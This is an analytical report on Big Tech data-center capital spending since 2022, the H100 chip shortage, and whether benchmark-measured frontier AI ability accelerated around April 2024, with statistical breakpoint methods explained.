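# Data-center spending by the largest technology companies since 2023 and the pace of frontier AI progress

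## What data-center spending buys and what counts as a steeper trend

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta are called hyperscalers because they run data centers at the largest scale in the world. All four are spending heavily on buildings, power equipment and chips for AI. Together they spent $251 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth yearly tally from a blog about the cloud business. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Over the same years, frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time of their release, improved a great deal. The question is whether they improved faster after spending rose and, if so, whether the spending was the reason.

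Charts showing that data-center spending and AI ability both rose between 2023 and 2026 cannot settle whether the spending sped up progress. Almost any two things that grew over that period are correlated. AI ability was already rising before the spending took off, so anyone would have expected it to keep rising. Ability also has no natural unit, as spending does, so a chartmaker can stretch one axis until the two curves match. A proper comparison has to start from what the money buys and what the ability line should look like if nothing unusual is happening.

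### What counts as capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years. It excludes operating expenses such as wages, electricity and ordinary rent. A server bought for cash is clearly capex, but finance leases are harder to classify. Under a finance lease, a company in effect buys an asset on credit. It uses a building or a rack of servers for most of the asset's life, pays in installments, and records the asset on its own balance sheet.

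Companies treat these leases differently in their announced capex. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, notes that Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has not yet paid for. Meta includes repayments on its leases instead of new leases, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. Epoch AI therefore rebuilds the series from the companies' regulatory filings, adding cash payments to new finance leases. Counting only cash can leave out much of a company's announced capex. In the third quarter of 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, Microsoft announced capex of $34.9 billion, but its cash payments for property and equipment were $19.4 billion, a little over half that amount.

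With Amazon, by contrast, the usual mistake is to overstate data-center spending. Its capex for 2025 was $134.7 billion, of which its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $96.5 billion, or 72%. The rest includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite constellation, so counting the whole sum as data-center spending overstates it by almost $40 billion. The AWS spending isn't all for AI either. None of the companies discloses what share of its capex goes into AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI bases its claim that AI drives the growth on their earnings calls.

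Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their annual figures don't line up with calendar years. A Microsoft forecast for "fiscal 2026", for example, covers July 2025 to June 2026. Reading it as calendar 2026 places the spending six months too late, which is a large error when the question is when a trend changed over only a few years.

Hyperscalers also use data centers that other companies build. Epoch AI leaves out operating leases (ordinary rentals) and says that this understates total investment. The gap can be large, as with Meta's $27 billion Louisiana data center, which Meta moved into a joint venture in which it holds 20%. Meta no longer records the construction as capex, and it will book its payments for the finished buildings as operating expenses. Fortune (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion in data-center leases that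 five hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun. Delays by outside landlords can also change the reported totals. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because third-party capacity was arriving late, so the cut is not evidence of weaker demand.

The opposite risk is counting the same money twice. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a data-center venture with SoftBank and Oracle, called Stargate, with its own spending figure. But Oracle buys equipment for Stargate sites and rents the capacity to OpenAI, so those purchases are already in Oracle's capex. Adding Stargate to a five-company total that includes Oracle, such as Epoch AI's, counts them again. (The four-company totals above leave Oracle out.) Adding the AI labs' compute spending also counts money twice. OpenAI owned no significant computing hardware in 2024, according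 to Epoch AI, so its compute spending that year was largely rent on machines whose purchase another company had already reported.

### From a dollar to a model

Data-center spending covers both computing hardware and the buildings that house it. In the third quarter of 2026, Google spent about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. Microsoft said a year earlier that roughly half of its spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives a rough capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt of data center, excluding custom chips such as Google's. At that price, $100 billion builds between three and four gigawatts.

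Some of the money adds no usable computing power today because it goes to future capacity or to the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Building also takes time. Platformonomics observes that Google didn't noticeably speed up its infrastructure deployment until more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and Google has about as much experience at this as any company.

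Capex measures spending over a period, while computing power accumulates. A company that spends the same amount two years running owns more chips at the end of the second year than at the end of the first, and the newer chips do more work per dollar. It can also shift money from ordinary servers to AI chips without raising total capex. AI compute can therefore grow quickly while capex stays flat, and a jump in capex increases the installed total only gradually.

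Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They do not use it all for frontier models. Google's hardware also serves Search, YouTube and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Google DeepMind's share is hard to judge from outside. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025.

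A lab divides its compute among inference (running finished models for users), experiments, and the final training runs that produce the released models. The share for final training runs can be small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that paid for final training runs. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. Of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

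Each of these shares can change from year to year. If capex doubles, the compute used for the next model could therefore grow by more or less than a factor of two, and the increase will come later.

### Two scales for ability

Epoch AI publishes one of the two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The number of points gained per year is therefore not meaningful by itself, but Epoch AI says a change in that rate does indicate faster or slower progress.

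The other scale is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Analysts plot it on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling adds the same height, so steady doubling makes a straight line and a shorter doubling time makes a steeper one.

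Both conventions are debatable. On the ECI, a 10-point gain counts as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and Epoch AI says that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. Whether a trend gets steeper depends on the scale used, so a bend that appears on both scales is better evidence than a bend on only one.

A third candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers find it useful for forecasting a model's strength at that stage. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. It is therefore a poor measure of progress in a period when labs came to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

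### What would make the line steeper

The test rests on a regularity: ability has tended to rise by roughly equal steps each time training compute multiplies by the same factor. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 brings about as much improvement as going from 10 to 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

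where k is the gain from extra compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k they needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same training recipe. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average was 0.168, on a scale where GPT-5 stands about one unit above the original GPT-4.

The time horizon behaves in much the same way. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for their different starting levels. The trend leveled off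 somewhat among the largest models, perhaps partly because developers had added parameters without adding training data. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The researchers acknowledge that two model families provide limited evidence.

If the regularity holds, compute that grows by a constant percentage each year produces a straight line. Suppose it grows 4-fold a year. That is a realistic pace for a leading lab's budget: You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that rate at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, though in dollars and for all uses of compute. Now suppose the rate rises to 8-fold. With k at 0.168, the gains from compute alone look like this:

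| Years elapsed | Compute at 4-fold a year | Gain in ability | Compute at 8-fold a year | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.23 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.47 | 64 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.70 | 512 | 1.05 |

If compute grows 4-fold each year, ability rises by a constant 0.23 a year. If compute grows 8-fold, ability rises by 0.35 a year. Doubling the yearly growth factor therefore makes the compute contribution 1.5 times as steep, which is a good deal less than most people would guess from the spending. This ratio is ln 8 / ln 4, which doesn't depend on k, so it holds even if three LLaMA families are a bad guide to frontier models.

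A spending curve that bends upward on an ordinary chart is no reason to expect a steeper line. Epoch AI's five-company capex series fits a constant growth rate of 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. If training compute had grown at any constant rate over that period, the regularity would predict a straight line. The relevant change is in the growth rate of the compute that labs actually use, and capex is only a distant proxy for that.

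The slope depends on the growth of compute and on the yearly rise in b, which researchers call algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI argues that better data may account for most of it. Even if compute keeps growing at the same rate, the line can steepen because b starts rising faster or because a new method raises k, so that each multiplication of compute produces a larger gain. Models can also use more compute when answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did. METR's original paper lists this among the things that might alter the time-horizon trend.

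The two parts may not be independent, because labs find better methods by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so in their model the entire slope is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If b doesn't depend on compute growth, faster compute growth increases only part of the slope.

A change in slope is hard to detect in real data because model scores are noisy and frontier releases are few. Ho and colleagues fit two straight segments joined at a breakpoint, estimate its date from the data, and compare the slopes on either side. On simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months. On simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They recommend treating a detection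 as a prompt to look for other evidence, which seems right given these results.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say the spending "worked" may mean that AI ability rose, which almost nobody disputes; that it rose faster than before, which would show up as a steeper trend; or that it rose faster because of the spending. The third claim requires that the trend steepened after the new compute was in use, that the extra compute was large enough to account for the change, and that other causes, such as better training methods, can't fully explain it on their own.

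People who agree on the second claim can still disagree on the third. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the past year, and that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the same speed-up but argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute alongside the help it got from AI. Accounting for that expansion lowers AI's estimated share to less than half.

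The spending could also have mattered a great deal even if the second claim is false. Keeping compute growing 4-fold a year takes ever larger sums, since chips do not get four times cheaper every year. If the hyperscalers had held their budgets at the 2023 level, the ability trend might well have flattened. A straight trend could still have depended on hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

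## Spending and chip supply, 2022 to 2024

The four hyperscalers spent slightly less on capex in 2023 than in 2022, then 57% more in 2024. Their combined spending changed little in 2023 because Microsoft was expanding fast while Amazon and Meta were cutting back.

| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change in 2023 | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | +2% | +63% |
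| Amazon | 58.3 | 48.1 | 77.7 | −17% | +61% |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | −12% | +40% |
| Microsoft | 24.8 | 35.2 | 55.6 | +42% | +58% |
| Total | 146.6 | 143.7 | 225.0 | −2% | +57% |

These figures are cash payments for property and equipment, minus any sale proceeds and incentives that a company reports. The first row comes from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*. Amazon reported purchases of $63.6 billion and proceeds of $5.3 billion for 2022, and a later Amazon release gives the net figures for 2023 and 2024. Meta's row uses results from Meta (2024) and Meta (2025) and includes repayments on finance leases.

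Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its row combines halves of two fiscal years. It spent $28.1 billion in fiscal 2023, including $12.6 billion from July to December 2022, which leaves $15.5 billion for the first half of calendar 2023. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY24 Q2* gives $19.7 billion for the second half, bringing the calendar-year total to $35.2 billion. In *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly*, Poleg also subtracts cumulative figures to get single quarters, but his total includes Oracle as well as these four companies.

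Other totals differ from this one but show a similar pattern. Vanguard gives $159 billion for 2022, $154 billion for 2023 and $241 billion for 2024, a fall of 3% and then a rise of 56%. Its chart calls the companies only "hyperscalers," but they probably include Oracle. Once Amazon's sale proceeds are added back, Vanguard's totals exceed the table's by $6–11 billion a year, about what Oracle spent. Platformonomics gives a higher total for 2024, $251 billion, mainly because it counts Microsoft's new finance leases, worth about $20 billion that year.

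### Why the total stood still in 2023

Amazon and Meta together cut their spending by $14.1 billion in 2023. Microsoft and Alphabet added $11.2 billion, nearly all of it at Microsoft. The near-zero change in the total is mostly a coincidence of timing, since Amazon and Meta were reversing decisions they had made before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Amazon had built warehouses rapidly during the pandemic and ended up with more than it needed. Its annual report, unlike its earnings releases, breaks down additions to property by business. Additions in the retail businesses fell from $30.4 billion in 2022 to $21.7 billion in 2023. (These figures count assets when Amazon acquires them, so they do not match its cash payments exactly.) The value of property that landlords were building to Amazon's specifications also fell, from $3.2 billion to $0.4 billion.

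Warehouses are only part of the explanation. Additions at AWS, the world's largest cloud company, also fell, from $27.8 billion in 2022 to $24.8 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Many customers were trimming their cloud bills, and AWS's sales growth had slowed to 12% by the third quarter of 2023. AWS's additions then jumped to $53.3 billion in 2024.

Meta's cut had more to do with AI. Its spending fell in 2023 partly because it had stopped work on several data centers in late 2022 to redesign them for AI hardware. It wrote off $1.3 billion of data-center assets, and it also cut its workforce by 22% in 2023. In February 2024 Meta told investors to expect higher spending as construction picked up on sites with the new design.

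Microsoft had a reason to increase its capital spending before the other companies did. In January 2023 it announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, and it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The investment itself wasn't capex, but supplying OpenAI with computing power required a lot of it. Microsoft's capex in July–December 2023 was 57% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY25 Q2* shows that it rose another 56% in the same months of 2024, to $30.7 billion. By this measure, Microsoft's spending was already growing about as fast in 2023 as in 2024, when the other companies' surge began.

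Alphabet's capital spending rose only 2% in 2023, but its make-up changed. Early that year, its finance chief, Ruth Porat, had told investors to expect more spending on technical infrastructure, less on offices, and a roughly unchanged total.

None of the four was short of money. In 2023 Alphabet spent $61.5 billion on share buybacks, almost twice its capex. Meta spent $19.8 billion on buybacks while cutting its capital budget. They could have bought many more AI chips if they had wanted to and Nvidia had been able to deliver them.

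### Estimating the rise in AI spending from Nvidia's sales

No hyperscaler reported its AI spending for 2023, but Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, publishes its data-center revenue every quarter. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2024 covers nearly the same period as calendar 2023.

Not all of that revenue came from hyperscalers. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, repeatedly told investors in 2023 and 2024 that large cloud providers accounted for about half. Applying one half to every year gives a rough estimate of what they bought:

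| Approximate calendar year | Nvidia data-center revenue, $ billion | Half of that revenue, $ billion | As a share of the four companies' capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 2023 | 47.5 | 23.8 | 17% |
| 2024 | 115.2 | 57.6 | 26% |

On this estimate, hyperscalers spent about $16 billion more on Nvidia hardware in 2023 than in 2022, although their total capex fell by $3 billion, so their spending on everything else must have fallen by about $19 billion. Amazon's retail businesses account for nearly $9 billion of that. Lower spending on offices, ordinary servers and the buildings Meta paused could plausibly account for much of the rest. Companies were also keeping their servers longer, so they had fewer to replace. Starting in January 2024, for example, Amazon assumed a longer life for its servers, which it expected to reduce its depreciation by $0.9 billion in the first quarter.

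The one-half share is the weakest part of the calculation, but AI spending still rises sharply in 2023 with other shares. It rises by $13 billion if the share is 40% in both years, and by almost $20 billion if it is 60%. The "large cloud providers" also differ slightly from the four companies in the table. They include Oracle and some Chinese companies, while Nvidia counts Meta, which has no cloud business, among its consumer internet customers.

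Nvidia's revenue doesn't include all AI spending. Google trains its models mainly on its own chips, TPUs, and Amazon was developing its own training chip, Trainium. Nvidia's revenue also leaves out most of the cost of the buildings, power equipment and cooling around its chips. The estimate therefore probably understates the four companies' total AI spending.

Nvidia's revenue shows that AI spending rose sharply, but it is a poor guide to how much the stock of computing power grew. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 57% in fiscal 2023 to 73% in fiscal 2024, so some of the extra revenue was profit on scarce chips. On the other hand, the H100, the new chip that customers were queuing for, could do roughly three times as much of the arithmetic used in training as its predecessor, the A100.

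Nvidia's quarterly revenue can be used to date the increase in AI hardware shipments more precisely than any capex series. Its data-center revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023, $10.3 billion in the next quarter, and $18.4 billion in the quarter ending in January 2024. The large increase in shipments therefore began in the middle of 2023, although total hyperscaler spending looked flat that year. The new hardware came too late to train GPT-4, the most prominent frontier model of 2023, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022.

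In 2024, the four companies' estimated Nvidia purchases rose by $34 billion, and the rest of their spending rose by almost $48 billion, or 40%. They were now both buying chips and expanding the data centers to put them in.

### How the H100 became scarce

Making an H100 takes several stages at different companies, and a delay at any stage can hold up the later ones. Output can't exceed what the slowest stage can handle, however much customers offer to pay.

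The first stage is wafer production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, etches the H100's circuits onto a disc of silicon about 30 centimeters across. The chip is so large that only about 60 fit on a disc, and the process takes hundreds of steps over months. But wafer production wasn't the main constraint in 2023, because demand for phones and PCs was weak and TSMC had spare capacity on its advanced production lines.

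High-bandwidth memory comes from other factories. An AI chip has to fetch enormous quantities of numbers from memory, and ordinary memory chips can't deliver them fast enough. Manufacturers therefore stack several memory chips on top of one another and run thousands of tiny vertical connections through the stack. The standard H100 uses five of these stacks, for a total of 80 gigabytes. SK Hynix, a Korean company, was the main supplier. In May 2024 it said that it had already sold its entire output of this memory for 2024 and almost all of it for 2025. (Memory ran short again in 2026.)

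The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon, whose fine wiring carries data between them. The assembly is then mounted on a base that connects it to the circuit board. Few products needed this before 2023, so TSMC had built little capacity. Its packaging lines could not keep up with an increase in orders that would have been small for its wafer factories.

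Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the shortage was in the company's CoWoS packaging capacity, not in the AI chips themselves. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and that the shortage would last about another year and a half.

Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell then build the finished chips into servers, usually eight to a machine, with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. They test the servers and ship them to the customer, who still needs a building with enough power to run them. This was less of a problem in 2023 than it later became.

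The worst of the H100 shortage lasted about a year. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait from order to delivery was eight to 11 months in late 2023 and had fallen to three or four months by February 2024. In April 2024 the head of Dell's Taiwan business put the wait at eight to 12 weeks.

The wait for a new order depends on the size of the backlog and the rate of delivery. If Nvidia has ten months' worth of orders and doubles its shipments, a new customer waits five months even if the backlog hasn't shrunk. Nvidia's data-center revenue slightly more than doubled between the quarter ending in July 2023 and the quarter ending in April 2024. Faster deliveries can therefore explain most of the shorter wait, though probably not all of it. Some buyers who ordered early for fear of missing out may have found they needed fewer chips than they had reserved.

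TSMC announced in July 2023 that it would roughly double its CoWoS capacity. It more than doubled capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2024 that demand still far exceeded supply. This is compatible with the shorter waits for the H100, because customers were by then ordering Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which needed more advanced packaging.

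During the shortage, access to chips mattered as much as money. In its July 2023 annual report, Microsoft listed the availability of AI processors among the risks to its data-center business. Amazon responded to the shortage with a service that let cloud customers book AI chips for short periods, so that they did not have to keep idle machines for fear of not getting them back. Amazon also announced the Trainium2 chip, which it said would train models up to four times as fast as the first version.

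Microsoft was the largest buyer of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that it bought about 485,000, compared with 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. The ranking is a poor measure of total computing power because Google and Amazon also had their own chips, but it is consistent with Microsoft's head start in spending.

Because of the shortage, the 2023 capex figures also understate how much AI hardware the companies wanted. A chip ordered in the autumn of 2023 and delivered the following summer counts as 2024 spending, or later if the buyer paid slowly. Some of the 57% increase in 2024 therefore came from 2023 demand that suppliers could not meet at the time.

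### The 2024 surge and the fear of underinvesting

Companies kept raising their spending plans during 2024. In February, Meta expected to spend $30–37 billion that year, explaining that its understanding of its AI capacity needs was still "evolving". By October, its range had risen to $37–40 billion and then to $38–40 billion (Meta, 2024). It spent $39.2 billion, more than the top of its February range.

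Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in April that demand for AI services somewhat exceeded the company's available capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in August that AWS's growth was accelerating again, which Amazon linked both to companies moving ordinary computing to the cloud and to generative AI. AWS's sales growth rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2023 to 19% by the second quarter of 2024, then stayed there through the end of the year while capex continued to climb. Current sales can't fully account for the size of the increase in capex, because Amazon was also building for demand that it expected later.

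Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, defended this spending in July 2024, telling investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He argued that Alphabet could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in the company, but could fall behind during a major shift in technology if it built too little. That same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he preferred to have capacity too early rather than too late because new data centers take so long to build. He also expected Meta's next model, Llama 4, to need almost ten times the training compute of Llama 3.

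This argument has some merit, because a company with too many data centers can slow construction and grow into them, whereas a company with too few can't get more for a year or longer. It applies better to buildings than to chips, which lose much of their value within a few years whether or not they are used. It also considers only one company's interests. Each of the four could be right to build early, and together they could still build too much, a possibility Zuckerberg acknowledged in an interview that summer.

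Executives also had an interest in sounding confident, since investors were asking when they would see a return. In February 2025, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy called AI probably the biggest technology shift and opportunity since the internet (Fortune, 2025). He expected capex of around $100 billion or more for the year and said that the "vast majority" would support AI. CIO Dive reported that he argued higher capex at AWS was a good sign for its business in the medium to long term. The companies' spending is better evidence of their beliefs than their executives' statements. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $31 billion in 2024, and its capex rose by almost as much, $29.5 billion.

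Not all of this money would go toward frontier models. Meta forecast $60–65 billion of capex for 2025 and said most of it would go to its core business, which is running social networks and selling advertisements on them.

Much of the 2024 spending also came late in the year. Meta spent $14.8 billion in the fourth quarter, 38% of its annual total. Amazon's capex over the preceding 12 months rose from $49.0 billion at the end of March, barely above its total for calendar 2023, to $55.0 billion at the end of June, $65.0 billion at the end of September and $77.7 billion at the end of December. Few of the chips Amazon bought in the autumn could have helped train a model released in 2024.

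Companies may pay for equipment after they receive it. At the end of 2024, Meta owed $7.1 billion for property and equipment it had recorded on its books, up from $4.1 billion a year earlier. Alphabet had $55.4 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, largely orders for technical infrastructure, and $32.5 billion of that was short-term. Some of the spending in the 2025 totals was under contract before the year began.

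## The combined benchmark index steepens in 2024

Between March 2023 and February 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by a third of a point. Over the following twelve months it rose by 16 points, four-fifths of the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trend looks steeper, and most analysts who have fitted lines to the index agree that it is. The estimated size and date of the change depend on how the index works and which kind of line the analysts fit.

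### How the index joins tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Weak models all score near zero on it, and strong models all score near 100%. Epoch AI points out that researchers can compare models only when their scores fall in between, and that models now pass through that range quickly. A chart of any single benchmark flattens near the top even if models keep improving, so it can't show whether progress has sped up.

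The ECI gets around this by using models that have taken both an older, easier test and a newer, harder one. Ho and colleagues, whose method the index uses, write the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The logistic function σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1, which one can think of as the chance of success on a typical question. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises with ability.

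Here is an invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 3:

| Model's ability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 0.5) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 90% | 10% |
| 2.00 | 99% | 50% |

The three models are evenly spaced in ability. Going from the middle model to the best one adds less than 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 40 on the hard one, but the formula counts both gains as the same increase in ability.

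Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the tests together. The formula doesn't include release dates or training compute, so the researchers didn't build in a straight or bent trend in ability over time.

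The scores alone can't fix the scale, because the predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set two reference values, giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the public index, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

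According to Epoch AI, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks and uses Bayesian modeling to give a range of plausible values for each score. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Some results come from the companies that made the models, which might report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit that bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. It also recalculates all the scores together whenever new results arrive, so an old model's score can change slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

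### A year without much of a record

These are the models that set a new record on the index from GPT-4 to the spring of 2025, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026:

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
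| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The flat first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scored only 121.9, more than four points below the March version, which suggests a good deal of noise. But even if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval and Claude 3 Opus's is at the top, the gain is 8 points in eleven and a half months, well short of the pace that followed.

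AI research kept advancing in 2023. GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model when it came out, and other developers spent the year catching up. Among models that anyone could download, scores rose from 109.7 for Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to 118.0 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B in December. A record line omits these gains. It jumps when one model arrives far ahead of its time and then goes flat, so anyone who starts measuring from that model will find a slow year after it.

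### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope using models released between December 2021 and December 2025. To reach back that far, it accepted models from before 2023 with only three benchmark scores. This gave it 149 models, 17 of which had set a record when they were released. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error.

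The best-fitting breakpoint is April 8, 2024. The record score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Refitting the lines to random resamples of the data gives a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio, so the data support some acceleration but leave its size uncertain.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the researchers also compared the models with AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. The evidence for the bent line was 13.5 times as strong as for the straight line by AIC, and about 6 times as strong by BIC. With only 17 points, however, statisticians usually apply a small-sample correction to AIC, which would cut the AIC ratio to about 4. In the resampled datasets, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Overall, the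 evidence for a bend is decent but not overwhelming.

Progress before the break was also much less steady than "8 points a year" suggests. Four of the 17 records fall between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose from 104.0 (DeepMind's Gopher) to 118.6 (GPT-3.5). Over the next two years it rose by less than 9 points. These early scores are uncertain. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI urges caution with scores for models from before 2023, though its conclusions change little when it leaves those models out.

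Using only data from 2023 onward, Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points a year. When they added older models, the speed-up shrank to about 1.7-fold and the break moved to the middle of 2024. This is expected, since the rapid gains of early 2022 make the period before the break look faster. The two analyses share a method and most of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

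Ho and colleagues tested this method on simulated data. They gave each simulated model a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They counted an acceleration as detected if the estimated slopes differed by more than a set factor.

Noise had the largest effect on how long the method took to detect an acceleration. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The share of models that sped up, from a quarter to all of them, mattered less, and the size of the acceleration, from twofold to eightfold, hardly mattered. For the real data the researchers used a threshold of two, so a monitoring system with that setting would have narrowly missed the 1.95-fold break of 2024.

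Besides the frequent false alarms, these simulations call for caution because they give each model one true ability, which every benchmark measures. Real benchmarks test different skills, so a method that works well in the simulations may give wrong results on real data.

### Four measures and eight curves

Comparing a straight line with a bent one leaves out many other possible shapes. For instance, progress could have been accelerating smoothly all along, with no distinct change in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more shapes on more measures.

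Two of its four measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, which the researchers built from tests ranging from school competition problems to FrontierMath, a set of very hard, research-level questions. They applied the ECI's logistic formula to individual questions, so each question had its own difficulty and slope. They built the fourth index in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

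To each measure they fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line;
- a line with at most one bend;
- two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
- five smooth curves that steepen over time, from one that does so very gradually to a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error on later models. They then added one model at a time, refitting and measuring again, until they reached the end of the data. They tested several forecast lengths but had decided in advance to rely mainly on errors over the following six months.

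They also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which models they counted. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day instead of every release. One carried the current record forward until a model beat it, and the other drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that a company releasing models more often wouldn't look as if it were progressing faster. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.
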